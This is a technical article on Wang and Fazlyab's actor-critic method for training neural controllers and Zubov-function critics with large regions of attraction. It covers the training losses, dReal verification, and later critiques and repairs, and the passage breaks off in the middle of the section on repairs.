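# Wang and Fazlyab's actor-critic physics-informed neural Lyapunov control

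## Regions of attraction and Zubov's equation

Actor-critic physics-informed neural Lyapunov control trains one neural network to bring a physical system to rest and a second meant to show from which starting states the first succeeds. In *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control*, Wang and Fazlyab (2024) aimed to make that set of starting states as large as possible and to have a solver check the result. Both worked at Johns Hopkins University, Jiarui Wang in computer science and Mahyar Fazlyab in electrical and computer engineering. They posted a first version on 13 March 2024 and a revision on 1 August, and the paper appeared the same year in *IEEE Control Systems Letters*. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) presented the method again in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, a tutorial that Fazlyab co-wrote.

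### The control problem

Control engineers describe a physical system by its state x, a list of numbers such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum, and by an equation for how the state changes:

x′ = f(x, u)

Here x′ is the rate of change of the state x, and u is the control input, such as a motor's torque. A controller is a rule π that determines the input from the current state, u = π(x). The system and controller together form the closed-loop system x′ = f(x, π(x)), whose future behavior depends only on its current state.

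An equilibrium is a state where the closed-loop system stays if it starts there. Designers usually choose coordinates so that the desired resting state is the origin, x = 0. The equilibrium input, u*, is the control value that holds the system at the origin. The origin is an equilibrium of the closed-loop system only if the controller outputs u*, or another value with the same effect, there.

A motor's torque limit restricts what a controller can do. Gravity exerts a torque of size m·g·l·sin θ on a pendulum of mass m and length l tilted by an angle θ from upright. If that is more than the motor can supply, a pendulum released from rest tips further over, whatever the controller does. So a controller may succeed from some states and fail from others. The region of attraction, which Wang and Fazlyab call the "domain of attraction", is the set of all starting states from which the closed-loop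 system converges to the equilibrium. They treat its size as a margin of robustness because a large region leaves room for disturbances and model errors.

Wang and Fazlyab assume that the function f is known. The controller must only use inputs from the allowed set, which they assume to be a convex polyhedron (for a single motor, an interval). It must also make the origin asymptotically stable, meaning that trajectories that start close enough to the origin stay close and converge to it. The region of attraction should be as large as possible.

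### Lyapunov functions and their sublevel sets

Simulation can show that particular starting states lead back to the origin, but there are infinitely many of them. Lyapunov's method, more than a century old, gets around this with a function V that behaves like stored energy. Write f(x) for the right-hand side of the closed-loop system, and let D be a set of states around the origin. A continuously differentiable V is a Lyapunov function on D if

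- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in D, and
- ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every x in D except the origin.

∇V(x)·f(x) is the Lie derivative, the rate at which V changes along the system's trajectories. By Lyapunov's theorem, the origin is asymptotically stable if such a V exists. If the sublevel set of all states with V(x) ≤ c is also bounded and lies inside D, it is part of the region of attraction. V decreases along any trajectory that starts in this set, so the trajectory cannot leave and converges to the origin.

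The containment in D is essential. Even if V decreases at a state, that state may not belong to the region of attraction, because the trajectory may leave D while V is still decreasing.

The method can certify much less than the full region of attraction because it certifies only sublevel sets of V. An example is the uncoupled system x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁³ and x₂′ = −x₂ + x₂³/16. The first coordinate returns to zero from anywhere between −1 and 1, and the second from anywhere between −4 and 4, so the region of attraction is a rectangle of area 16. The function V = x₁² + x₂² satisfies all three conditions on the entire rectangle, but its sublevel sets are discs, and the largest that fits has radius 1 and area 3.14, about a fifth of the rectangle. The function V = x₁² + x₂²/16 proves the same stability, but its sublevel sets are ellipses, and the largest that fits covers 79% of the rectangle.

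### The loss of Neural Lyapunov Control

For nonlinear systems in general nobody has a recipe for V. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, proposed to search for it by gradient descent, with a neural network for V and a controller that changes alongside it. Their loss, the Lyapunov risk, is the average over sampled states x of

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x))) + V(0)²

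so each term measures the violation of one of Lyapunov's conditions. Chang and colleagues start the controller from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard optimal linear controller, because they found it hard to learn a good one from random initial values. After each round of training a solver looks for states that violate the conditions. Any it finds join the training set, and the procedure ends when there are none.

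Every true Lyapunov function brings this loss to its minimum of zero. Wang and Fazlyab point out that the function that is zero everywhere does too, because it is never negative, its gradient vanishes, and V(0) = 0. The solver cannot falsely certify this function, since it counts any state with V(x) ≤ 0 as a violation. But training can get stuck there, because the counterexamples also add nothing to the loss when V = 0. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) prevents this with a positivity margin. It changes the first term of the loss to max(0, ρ·min(‖x‖, κ) − V(x)), where ρ and κ are positive constants, so the zero function has a positive loss at every state except the origin.

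A deeper trouble is that nothing in the Lyapunov risk favours a large region of attraction. Chang and colleagues therefore add a regulariser, an extra term meant to widen the level sets, and they show an example in which the region grows. Wang and Fazlyab give it as (‖x‖ − αV(x))², where α is a constant to tune. That expression is smallest when V(x) = ‖x‖/α, a function whose sublevel sets are balls. For a region of attraction that is roughly round this does no harm. For the rectangle above it pulls V toward just the shape that certifies a fifth of the area. (Chang and colleagues print the term without the square; since ‖x‖ does not depend on the networks, in that form it merely pushes V upward.)

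### Maximal Lyapunov functions and Zubov's theorem

Wang and Fazlyab's alternative is to take the shape from the closed-loop system itself. Let x(t) be the trajectory that starts at x, and define

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖ dt

with V(x) = ∞ where the integral diverges. V adds up the distance from the origin over all future time. From a start outside the region of attraction the trajectory never comes within some fixed distance of the origin, so the total is infinite. From a start inside, the trajectory comes close and dies out, and the total is finite if it dies out fast enough. Moving the start a little way along the trajectory removes the first slice of the integral, hence V falls at the rate ‖x‖:

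∇V(x)·f(x) = −‖x‖

Such a function, finite exactly on the region of attraction and growing to infinity at its boundary, is called a maximal Lyapunov function. Vannelli and Vidyasagar (1985), in *Maximal lyapunov functions and domains of attraction for autonomous nonlinear systems*, introduced the concept and derived a partial differential equation for it. Other positive functions of the state can replace ‖x‖.

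The proviso about speed matters because convergence alone does not make the integral finite. In the system x′ = −x³, every trajectory converges to the origin, but so slowly that the integral of |x(t)| is infinite from every nonzero start. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, show that the integral of x² is also infinite for this system. They note that this problem does not arise when trajectories near the origin converge exponentially and the integrand is Lipschitz there, as ‖x‖ is.

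Vladimir Zubov's earlier theorem, in his book *Methods of A. M. Lyapunov and Their Application*, characterises the same region by a function that stays finite. Let A be an open set around the origin. Then A is the region of attraction if and only if there are continuous functions W and Ψ such that

- W(0) = 0, and 0 < W(x) < 1 for every other x in A,
- Ψ(0) = 0, and Ψ(x) > 0 for every other x,
- outside any small ball around the origin, W and Ψ both stay above some positive constant,
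- W(x) → 1 as x approaches the boundary of A, and
- ∇W(x)·f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)) for every x in A.

The last line is Zubov's equation. At points where W is not differentiable, the left side becomes the rate of change of W along the trajectory.

Why these conditions pick out the region of attraction is visible from a short calculation. By Zubov's equation, 1 − W grows along a trajectory at the relative rate Ψ, so

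1 − W(x(t)) = (1 − W(x(0))) · exp(∫₀^t Ψ(x(s)) ds)

Suppose W starts below 1. The left side can never exceed 1, so the integral of Ψ over all time is at most −log(1 − W(x(0))), which is finite. Since Ψ stays above a positive constant outside any small ball around the origin, the trajectory can spend only a finite time outside the ball. It must therefore come arbitrarily close to the origin. Because W only decreases along the trajectory and stays above a positive constant outside the ball, the trajectory eventually remains inside. On the boundary, where W = 1, the right side of Zubov's equation is zero and W does not change, so trajectories that start on the boundary remain on it.

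Wang and Fazlyab's statement of the theorem omits the lower bounds on W and Ψ. These bounds hold automatically when the region of attraction is bounded, but they are needed when it is unbounded, because otherwise a trajectory could go to infinity while Ψ decayed to zero and its integral stayed finite.

### From V to W

A single formula turns the maximal Lyapunov function into a solution of Zubov's equation:

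W(x) = tanh(αV(x)), with W(x) = 1 where V(x) = ∞

for a positive constant α. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², and V falls at the rate ‖x‖, so

∇W(x)·f(x) = −α(1 − W(x)²)‖x‖ = −α(1 + W(x))‖x‖ · (1 − W(x))

which is Zubov's equation with Ψ(x) = α(1 + W(x))‖x‖. Kang, Sun and Xu (2021), in *Data-Driven Computational Methods for the Domain of Attraction and Zubov's Equation*, proved that a W of this form meets all the conditions of the theorem. The choice of tanh is a convenience, and 1 − exp(−αV) works as well. W is the Zubov function of the closed-loop system, and the region of attraction is the set where W(x) < 1.

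The change from V to W is important for a neural network because V goes to infinity at a boundary whose position is not known in advance, and no network can output infinity. W stays between 0 and 1. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) observe in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* that W also extends continuously to the whole space, with the value 1 everywhere outside the region of attraction. One can therefore train on a box larger than the region without first knowing where the region ends.

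Camilli, Grüne and Wirth (2005) credit Zubov's method as the first to allow the numerical construction of regions of attraction for general nonlinear systems. Researchers applied neural networks to it much later. Kang and colleagues computed W by simulating trajectories and fitted a network to the values, without using Zubov's equation in training. One of their examples was a model of the New England power grid with ten generators. Liu and colleagues trained a network with a loss that includes the squared residual of Zubov's equation, where the residual is the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation at sampled points. They then used a solver to verify the learned function.

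Both groups studied systems with a fixed right-hand side and no controller to design. Wang and Fazlyab let the controller change as well, so they can try to enlarge the region of attraction that W describes. That description is exact only for the true solution of the equation, not for a network that approximates it. Liu and colleagues report that in many of their examples the solver could not confirm sublevel sets with c nearly as close to 1 as the theory allows.

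### A worked example

The system x′ = −x + x³ has one state and no control input, and is simple enough to work out by hand. Its equilibria are −1, 0 and 1. The state moves toward 0 between −1 and 1 and away from 0 beyond them, so the region of attraction of 0 is the interval (−1, 1).

For x between 0 and 1 the equation for V reads V′(x)·(−x + x³) = −x, where V′ is the derivative with respect to x. Dividing gives V′(x) = 1/(1 − x²), and with V(0) = 0 the solution is V(x) = artanh x. By symmetry V(x) = artanh |x| on the whole interval, and it goes to infinity at both ends, as a maximal Lyapunov function should. With α = 1 the Zubov function is then simply

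W(x) = tanh(artanh |x|) = |x|

Substituting W into Zubov's equation confirms this. For positive x, W has slope 1, so the left side is −x + x³. The right side is −(1 + x)·x·(1 − x), which expands to the same expression. For negative x, the slope is −1 and both sides equal x − x³.

Other values of α leave the region of attraction where it is and change how W climbs toward 1:

| x | W for α = 0.05 | W for α = 1 | W for α = 1.5 |
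|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.500 | 0.677 |
| 0.9 | 0.073 | 0.900 | 0.976 |
| 0.99 | 0.132 | 0.990 | 0.999 |

With α = 0.05, W is still near zero at x = 0.9 and reaches one half only when x is within a billionth of the boundary. No network of ordinary size would reproduce such a sharp rise. With a much larger α, W is close to 1 over most of the interval. Wang and Fazlyab therefore choose α so that αV(x) stays in the steep part of the tanh curve over the states they sample. They use values from 0.05, for a system whose long trajectories make V large, to 1.5.

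In this example, Zubov's equation alone does not determine W. For x between 0 and 1, W = tanh(α·artanh x + C) satisfies it for every constant C, and so does the constant function W = 1. Only the condition W(0) = 0 forces C to be zero. Unlike the Lyapunov risk, Zubov's equation rules out the zero function, which does not solve it away from the origin. The loss must still exclude the constant solution W = 1 by other means.

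W = |x| has a kink at the origin, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. Wang and Fazlyab state their theorems for continuously differentiable functions, which this W is not. The kink comes from the integrand ‖x‖, which has the same corner. Liu and colleagues find it even in x′ = −x, where V(x) = |x|, and handle such cases with viscosity solutions, a generalised notion of solution that permits corners. A network built from smooth functions can only round off the kink, so longer training cannot fully eliminate its error near the origin. A smooth integrand avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues solve the same cubic system using the exponential link and |x|² in place of |x|, and obtain W = 1 − (1 − x²)^(α/2), which is x² when α = 2.

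## How the controller and the Zubov function are trained together

Wang and Fazlyab borrow the actor-critic structure from reinforcement learning, where a critic estimates how good the current controller is and an actor uses that estimate to improve the controller. Their critic is a network Ŵ(x) that approximates the Zubov function W of the current closed-loop system, with a sigmoid at the output to keep Ŵ between 0 and 1. The actor is the controller network π(x). Both networks are small. For an inverted pendulum, the critic has two hidden layers of 20 units and the controller has two of 5. Both start from random weights, whereas Chang and colleagues started their controller from LQR.

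### One training step

At the start of each step, the algorithm randomly draws K = 64 states x from the sampling region R1 and another 64 states y from the boundary of the region of interest R2, which is R1 stretched by a factor of two.

It then simulates the closed-loop system from M = 8 of the states in R1 with a fourth-order Runge-Kutta integrator, which evaluates f four times per time step. Adding up the distance from the origin along each trajectory gives an estimate of V(x). Simulation takes the most computation, because each trajectory needs many evaluations of f, while the other terms of the loss need at most one per state.

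The step ends with one gradient update on the sum of five terms, which Wang and Fazlyab weight in the same way for all their test systems:

- 5 · Ŵ(0)²
- the average over the 8 simulated states of (Ŵ(x) − tanh(αV(x)))²
- the average over the 64 states in R1 of (∇Ŵ(x)·f(x, π(x)) + α(1 − Ŵ(x))(1 + Ŵ(x))‖x‖)²
- 0.5 · the average over the same 64 states of ∇Ŵ(x)·f(x, π(x)) / ‖∇Ŵ(x)‖
- 5 · the average over the 64 boundary states of |Ŵ(y) − 1|

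The first three terms train the critic by penalising a nonzero value at the origin, a mismatch with the simulated values, and the residual of Zubov's equation. The fourth term trains the actor by making Ŵ fall as fast as possible along trajectories. The fifth raises Ŵ to 1 on the boundary of R2. Wang and Fazlyab added it because a random controller may send trajectories to infinity. Since the actor lowers Ŵ, a high value on the boundary leads the controller to steer trajectories away from it early in training.

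The simulated values are needed because the constant function Ŵ = 1 solves Zubov's equation and also satisfies the boundary term. Without them, only the first term penalizes this solution, and the network can reduce that term with a narrow dip at the origin. The residual is then large only inside the dip, where few of the 64 samples fall. The second term prevents this, because every simulated trajectory that converges supplies a target below 1. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a separate group studying systems with disturbances, add simulated values for the same reason. In *Learning Robust Regions of Attraction Using Rollout-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, they warn that training on the residual and boundary values alone is likely to produce degenerate solutions.

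The simulation stops after a finite time, so even a diverging trajectory yields a finite estimate of V. The target for that trajectory, tanh(αV), is close to 1 only if the simulation runs long enough. With α = 0.05, the value used for the double integrator, the estimate must reach about 60 for the target to reach 0.995.

### Updating both networks at once

The Lie derivative ∇Ŵ(x)·f(x, π(x)) appears in both the third and fourth terms and depends on both networks. Plain gradient descent could therefore reduce the residual by fitting the controller to a wrong critic, or reduce the actor's term by changing Ŵ instead of improving π.

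One remedy is to alternate, freezing one network while the other trains. Wang and Fazlyab use a stop-gradient operator, written sg, which leaves a quantity's value unchanged but makes differentiation treat it as a constant. For example, the derivative of x·sg(ax) with respect to x is ax; without sg, it would be 2ax. They apply sg to π(x) in the third term and to the normalised gradient of Ŵ in the fourth. The third term then changes only the critic and the fourth only the actor, so a single step can update both networks.

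V(x) also depends on the controller through the simulated trajectory. The printed loss has no stop-gradient on that trajectory, so the separation is complete only if the code treats the simulated values as constants.

### What the actor learns

The double integrator, x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = u, is the simplest of the test systems. It describes a cart on a frictionless track with position x₁, velocity x₂ and a force u between −1 and 1. Its Lie derivative is

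∇Ŵ(x)·f(x, u) = (∂Ŵ/∂x₁)·x₂ + (∂Ŵ/∂x₂)·u

The controller can influence only the second part, which is most negative when u is −1 where Ŵ increases with x₂ and +1 where Ŵ decreases with x₂. If the cart is to the right of the origin and moving right, more speed to the right keeps it away longer, so Ŵ increases with x₂ and the controller should push left with full force. If the cart is moving left so fast that it is about to overshoot the origin, Ŵ decreases with x₂ and the controller should brake by pushing right with full force.

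The expression is linear in u and the loss does not penalize control effort, so nothing favours intermediate forces. Because the network is continuous, its output must still pass through zero somewhere between the two zones, but no term in the loss requires this to happen at the origin.

Wang and Fazlyab divide by ‖∇Ŵ(x)‖ so that steep and flat parts of Ŵ count equally. For the scalar system x′ = −x + x³ with α = 0.05, W is about 37 times as steep at x = 0.99 as at x = 0.5, so without normalisation the samples near the boundary would dominate the actor's training. However, normalisation also gives full weight to the gradient's direction where Ŵ is almost flat, and there the direction may be little more than approximation error.

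### Why the region should grow

Wang and Fazlyab do not prove that these updates enlarge the region of attraction. The following argument, which is not theirs, explains why one might expect the region at least not to shrink.

Suppose that the critic is exact and that V, the maximal Lyapunov function of the old controller, is differentiable on the old region of attraction. There V falls at the rate ‖x‖ under the old controller. Because W = tanh(αV), the gradients of W and V point the same way, so an input that makes W fall faster also makes V fall faster. Now take a new controller under which V falls at least as fast as before at every state in the region:

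∇V(x)·f(x, π_new(x)) ≤ −‖x‖

A trajectory of the new closed-loop system that starts in the old region cannot leave it, because V would have to rise to infinity on the way out. Integrating the inequality along the trajectory gives

∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖ dt ≤ V(x(0))

The left side is the new controller's V. This V is finite wherever the old controller's V was, so the new region of attraction contains the old one.

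The condition "at every state" is the weak point, because a gradient step lowers an average over 64 samples and may make the Lie derivative worse elsewhere. The critic is also approximate, especially in the early steps, when it has barely begun to fit a controller that is still changing.

The argument also leaves open how the region could gain new states. Outside the region W equals 1, so an exact critic has no slope there and gives the actor no direction. Consider x′ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, and a controller that outputs −2x, capped at 0.5 in size. Its region of attraction is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. Between 0 and 0.5, W increases with x, so the actor's term drives u toward −1. Above 0.5 an exact W is flat, but a controller network trained to output nearly −1 just below 0.5 will output something similar just above it, and those states then join the region. The next critic has a slope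 there, and the process can repeat until the region approaches the interval from −1 to 1, beyond which no allowed input moves the state back.

The critic's smoothness can also help. A small network cannot easily level off at the exact boundary, so Ŵ tends to keep rising for some distance beyond it, and the boundary term holds Ŵ near 1 farther out. If Ŵ slopes upward toward the edge of R2, the actor learns to push the state inward even from places where the current controller fails. Growth therefore depends on how the networks interpolate, which Zubov's theorem does not guarantee anything about.

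### Comparison with policy iteration

Optimal control has an older procedure of the same kind with a firmer guarantee. Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Policy Iteration*, study systems of the form x′ = f(x) + g(x)u with a running cost Q(x) + uᵀRu, where Q is positive away from the origin and R is a positive definite matrix. Policy iteration alternates two steps. The evaluation step computes the total future cost V of the current controller κ by solving

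Q(x) + κ(x)ᵀRκ(x) + ∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)κ(x)) = 0

and the improvement step replaces the controller with

κ_new(x) = −½R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V(x)

which minimises the left side of the first equation. Because effort has a cost, the best input is proportional to the slope of V, and it does not jump between extremes as on the double integrator.

Meng and colleagues prove that if the first controller is admissible, so is every later one, and that V never rises from one round to the next and converges to the optimal cost. A controller is admissible if it is Lipschitz continuous, outputs zero at the origin, and brings every state in a given set to the origin at finite cost. Wang and Fazlyab start without any of these guarantees. Their first controller is random, its output at the origin is unconstrained, and they are trying to enlarge the set of states it can bring to the origin. They also take a single gradient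 step instead of solving the evaluation equation in full, as policy iteration does.

Even policy iteration loses its guarantee when a network only approximates V. Meng and colleagues ran it on an inverted pendulum using two networks with one hidden layer each, one with 50 units and the other with 100. Both runs seemed to converge after about five rounds, and the plots of V looked alike, but the controller from the smaller network did not stabilise the pendulum. For larger systems, they added a loss term that ties the controller's slope at the origin to that of a stabilising linear controller. Wang and Fazlyab's loss has no similar term.

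### Building in the control limits

The obvious way to keep the controller within the allowed set of inputs is to project its output, replacing it with the nearest allowed input. If each input has its own upper and lower limit, projection clips each input to its limits. If the allowed set is a general convex polyhedron, the program must solve a small optimisation problem at each state and differentiate through the solution during training.

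Wang and Fazlyab propose a cheaper construction. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the vertices of the allowed set, and let the network output one number per vertex. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights p₁(x), …, pₙ(x) that add up to 1, and the controller outputs the weighted average

π(x) = p₁(x)v₁ + … + pₙ(x)vₙ

A weighted average of the vertices always lies in the polyhedron, so no optimisation is needed. The drawback is that there can be many vertices. A box for ten separate inputs has 1,024, although clipping each input would be enough in that case.

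In the experiments every input had to lie between −1 and 1, so Wang and Fazlyab put a tanh function at the controller's output. For a single input, this is equivalent to the softmax construction with vertices −1 and 1, because the weighted average for network outputs a and b equals tanh((b − a)/2). All four test systems have one input, so the experiments do not show how the softmax performs on a more complicated input set.

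### Choosing α and the two regions

The user chooses α, R1 and R2, and Wang and Fazlyab examined the effect of other choices in the preprint version of the paper. When R1 is too large, Ŵ collapses to 1. This follows from the loss, because if R1 extends far beyond the current region of attraction, nearly all of the eight simulated trajectories diverge and have targets close to 1. The constant solution then fits the simulated values, Zubov's equation and the boundary term at almost every sampled state. Once Ŵ is flat, the actor has no useful slope for improving the controller, and the trajectories keep diverging.

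The boundary term is correct only if the region of attraction lies inside R2. For the double integrator, some controllers stabilize the system from every state in the plane, so the true W can be below 1 on the whole boundary of R2, and the boundary term then conflicts with Zubov's equation. A larger ratio of R2 to R1 moves this conflict away from the sampled states. But it also widens the band between R1 and R2, where the loss includes no sampled residuals, although the later check covers it. With the ratio of 2 and two state variables, that band makes up three quarters of R2.

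Wang and Fazlyab set α to 0.1 for the Van der Pol oscillator, 0.2 for the pendulum and 1.5 for a path-following bicycle. A trajectory with V = 20 has a target of 0.76 with the double integrator's α, but with the bicycle's α the target is indistinguishable from 1, as if the trajectory had diverged. Wang and colleagues note that a steeper function tends to give more conservative estimates of the region and to be more sensitive to training errors.

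### Later changes to the training scheme

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) kept the actor, the critic and most of the loss but generated the training data differently. They also built the controller so that its output at the origin is always u*.

Their first change addresses the cost of simulation. Trajectories take different lengths of time to converge, which makes it awkward to process many in parallel. Li and colleagues simulate only up to a short time T and let the critic supply the rest:

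W(x) = tanh(α∫₀ᵀ ‖x(t)‖ dt + artanh W(x(T)))

This holds exactly for the true W, because the total distance equals the distance up to T plus the distance remaining from x(T). They report a benefit even with T = 0.01 seconds, and about 50 one-millisecond steps are often enough. However, short simulations cannot expose the constant solution as full ones can, because a critic that is close to 1 everywhere produces targets close to 1 everywhere. Avoiding it therefore depends more on the loss terms at the origin and the boundary. Li and colleagues found that these two terms should have high weights and the residual a low one, perhaps because a dominant residual makes the loss harder to minimise.

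The second change is in which states are sampled. In a system with many state variables, the region of attraction fills a tiny part of any box around it, so uniform sampling yields almost entirely states outside the region. For a pole balanced on a cart, a system with four state variables, the final region took up less than 1% of the training box. Training only on outside states can shrink the estimated region to nothing, and training only on inside states gives no signal to enlarge it. Li and colleagues therefore move random points along the critic's gradient until one batch lies where Ŵ is below a threshold c just under 1, and another lies where Ŵ is as close to 1 as possible.

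Third, the training box grows, so the user no longer has to guess R1. The box starts small, which avoids the collapse described above. At intervals, the program simulates trajectories that start inside the estimated region and resizes the box to contain the ones that converge, plus a margin. For the double integrator, the box grew from ±1 in both variables to ±27.6 in position and ±9.6 in velocity.

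The last change is a second training stage, meant to fix the small violations of Lyapunov's conditions that random samples miss. Wang and Fazlyab run a solver only after training and don't use its results to train further. Li and colleagues search by gradient ascent for states where Ŵ fails to decrease, and train on the worst of them until the search finds no more. An added penalty keeps Ŵ nearly unchanged at the origin and close to 1 at the edge of the box, so that this stage preserves the shape learned in the first. Chang and colleagues had used counterexamples from the start of training, but Li and colleagues found that without a good starting point, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them.

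## What the check after training proves

A low training loss does not prove that Ŵ falls along every trajectory. The loss is an average over finitely many states, 64 per step, and nothing constrains the networks' outputs between them. If Ŵ rises on a patch that covers a thousandth of R1, a batch of 64 random states misses the patch about 94% of the time, and a state that lands there gets only 1/64 of the weight in the average.

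Near the origin, Ŵ can fail to decrease even where the critic's residual in Zubov's equation is tiny. An exact Zubov function decreases at the rate α(1 − W²)‖x‖, which is at most 0.005 for α = 0.05 and a state 0.1 from the origin. With a residual of 0.005 there, Ŵ may not decrease at all, yet the squared residual in the loss is only 0.000025.

### The three conditions

Wang and Fazlyab therefore check the trained networks with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any point satisfies a logical formula. They choose a level c between 0 and 1 and a small radius ε, and check three conditions:

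- positivity: Ŵ(x) > Ŵ(0) for every x in R2 with Ŵ(x) < c and ‖x‖ ≥ ε
- decrease: ∇Ŵ(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0 for the same states
- boundary: Ŵ(x) > c for every x on the boundary of R2

If all three hold, the states in R2 with Ŵ(x) < c form the certified region. The positivity condition compares Ŵ(x) with Ŵ(0) because a sigmoid never outputs 0. Subtracting the constant Ŵ(0) does not change the Lie derivative, and Wang and Fazlyab conclude that Ŵ(x) − Ŵ(0) is a Lyapunov function on the certified region.

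The boundary condition keeps trajectories from leaving R2 while Ŵ is still falling. Take the system x′ = −x + x³ again, with R2 the interval from −2 to 2, and suppose that training produced

Ŵ(x) = 1.8x² / (1 + x⁴)

This function rises from 0 at the origin to 0.9 at x = 1, which is roughly correct, but then falls to 0.42 at x = 2. Beyond x = 1, the state diverges to infinity, and Ŵ decreases as it does. With c = 0.8, the positivity and decrease conditions hold at every state between 1.29 and 2, even though none of these states is in the region of attraction. Ŵ fails the boundary condition because 0.42 is less than 0.8.

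Omitting such a condition can cause problems in practice. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, Li, Zhong and colleagues found that Fossil 2.0, another tool that searches for controllers and Lyapunov functions, occasionally reported success with a controller that could not stabilise any trajectory. They believe that one of the tool's certificates lacks this condition.

### How dReal searches for a violation

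Wang and Fazlyab use dReal, a solver for formulas over the real numbers that may contain functions such as tanh and sine. To check the decrease condition, they use it to search for a violation, which is an x in R2 with Ŵ(x) < c, ‖x‖ ≥ ε and a Lie derivative of at least 0. dReal divides R2 into boxes and, for each box, computes an interval guaranteed to contain every value of each expression. It discards a box if the intervals rule out a violation and otherwise splits it.

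For example, the function Ŵ(x) = x² has the Lie derivative −2x² + 2x⁴ for the same scalar system. For x between 0.8 and 0.9, the first term is at most −1.28 and the second at most 1.3122, which gives an upper bound of about 0.03 on the sum. Because this bound is positive, it does not rule out a violation, although the true value never exceeds −0.30. Splitting the interval at 0.85 gives upper bounds of about −0.24 and −0.13. Both are negative, so dReal can discard both halves.

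If dReal discards every box, it returns "unsat", which means that no state satisfies the formula, so the condition holds everywhere it should. Provided the solver has no bugs, this proves the condition for the equations and network weights in the formula, but not for a real machine that behaves differently from f.

The other, weaker answer, "δ-sat", means that some state satisfies the formula once its inequalities are loosened by a small tolerance δ. That state may be a real violation or only close to one, so dReal can raise a false alarm, but it cannot miss a violation.

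Wang and Fazlyab use bisection to look for the largest c that passes. They test a value, move up if it passes and down if it fails, and halve the remaining interval each time. This works because lowering c makes all three conditions easier to satisfy. Ten rounds locate c to within about 0.001, but every round needs a new run of the solver. For the Lorenz system, which has three state variables, they skipped bisection because verification took too much computation.

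### What the excluded ball costs

Wang and Fazlyab leave out the ball of radius ε around the origin "to avoid numerical errors". The Lie derivative is exactly 0 at the origin of a stable system, and nearby it is too small for the solver to distinguish from 0. For Ŵ(x) = x², the bound on an interval from 0 to h is 2h⁴. This is positive for every h > 0, so the solver can't decide the box next to the origin however finely it splits it. The tolerance is also a problem, because with δ = 0.001 and α = 0.05, even an exact Zubov function would trigger a false alarm within 0.02 of the origin.

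Real violations can also occur near the origin. A trained critic rarely has its minimum exactly at the origin, and its gradient is zero at the minimum, so Ŵ does not decrease there. The ball has to be large enough to contain that point. The paper gives no value for ε.

Wang and Fazlyab do not work out what remains of the guarantee without the ball, so the following analysis is not theirs. Let m be the largest value of Ŵ on the ball, and suppose m < c. Let the core be the set of states x in R2 with Ŵ(x) ≤ m, which is the smallest sublevel set of Ŵ that contains the ball.

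While a trajectory in the certified region has Ŵ > m, it is outside the ball, so Ŵ decreases. The trajectory cannot reach the boundary of R2, because Ŵ exceeds c there. Between the starting level and m, Ŵ decreases at a rate of at least some positive constant, because a continuous function that is negative on a closed and bounded set has a negative maximum there. The trajectory therefore reaches the core in finite time. It stays there, because leaving would require Ŵ to rise above m at states outside the ball.

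If m ≥ c, this argument fails. A trajectory could enter the ball, where the check does not restrict Ŵ, leave it at a point where Ŵ is above c, and escape. One more solver query could rule this out by showing that no state in the ball has Ŵ(x) ≥ c.

A trajectory that reaches the core need not converge to the origin. Inside the core, it might settle at a different equilibrium or circle forever. The decrease condition implies that any equilibrium in the certified region must lie in the ball, because Ŵ cannot fall while the state is not moving. Any closed orbit in the region must at least pass through the ball, because Ŵ cannot fall all the way around a loop.

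### Controllers that push at the origin

Wang and Fazlyab's loss and network design do not force the controller to output the equilibrium input u* at the origin. Li and colleagues tested the controllers released with the code and found that none of them did. At the origin, the controllers for the double integrator and the Van der Pol oscillator should both output 0, but they output 0.3733 and −0.0633, respectively. In the preprint of their paper, Li and colleagues call the convergence guarantee "unsound" for this reason.

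In the double integrator, x₂′ = u, which means a cart at rest at the target accelerates to the right with 37% of the maximum force. The origin is not an equilibrium, so no trajectory can converge to it.

The cart may still come to rest near the origin. If the controller pushes a resting cart to the right at the origin and to the left at some position farther right, its output must be 0 at some point in between, and a cart at rest there stays at rest. If that point is in the certified region, the decrease condition implies that it is within ε of the origin. The output then drops from 0.3733 to 0 over a distance shorter than ε, so for ε = 0.1 its average slope is steeper than 3.7.

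A check with a small enough ε would have exposed the flaw. The controller is continuous, so its output stays above, say, 0.18 throughout some neighbourhood of the origin. If the check kept passing as ε shrank, the core would eventually fit inside this neighbourhood. Trajectories would then have to stay in a small set while the cart's velocity grew by at least 0.18 every second, which is impossible. So the check must fail below some ε, and passing at a larger ε does not show that the origin is an equilibrium.

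Li and colleagues are right that the check does not establish convergence to the origin. The weaker conclusion still holds, whether or not the origin is an equilibrium. If the three conditions hold and m is less than c, every trajectory from the certified region ends up in the core. How useful that is depends on the size of the core, and therefore on ε.

The released code for Chang and colleagues' Neural Lyapunov Control has a related fault. Its controller has no bias terms, so it always outputs 0 at the origin. Li and colleagues note that this is correct for the inverted pendulum but wrong for the path-following vehicle, whose equilibrium input is not 0.

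### Two repairs

Li and colleagues repair the controller by building the equilibrium input into its formula. For a single input between −b and b, and a network N, they use

π(x) = b · tanh(N(x) − N(0) + artanh(u*/b))

At x = 0 the two network terms cancel, so the output is u* for any weights. The same construction applies to each input when there are several.

This makes the origin an equilibrium, but not necessarily a stable one. Their second repair replaces the excluded ball with a sublevel set of Ŵ. For two levels c₁ < c₂ and a box around the origin, they check that

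- Ŵ falls at every state in the box with c₁ ≤ Ŵ(x) ≤ c₂, and
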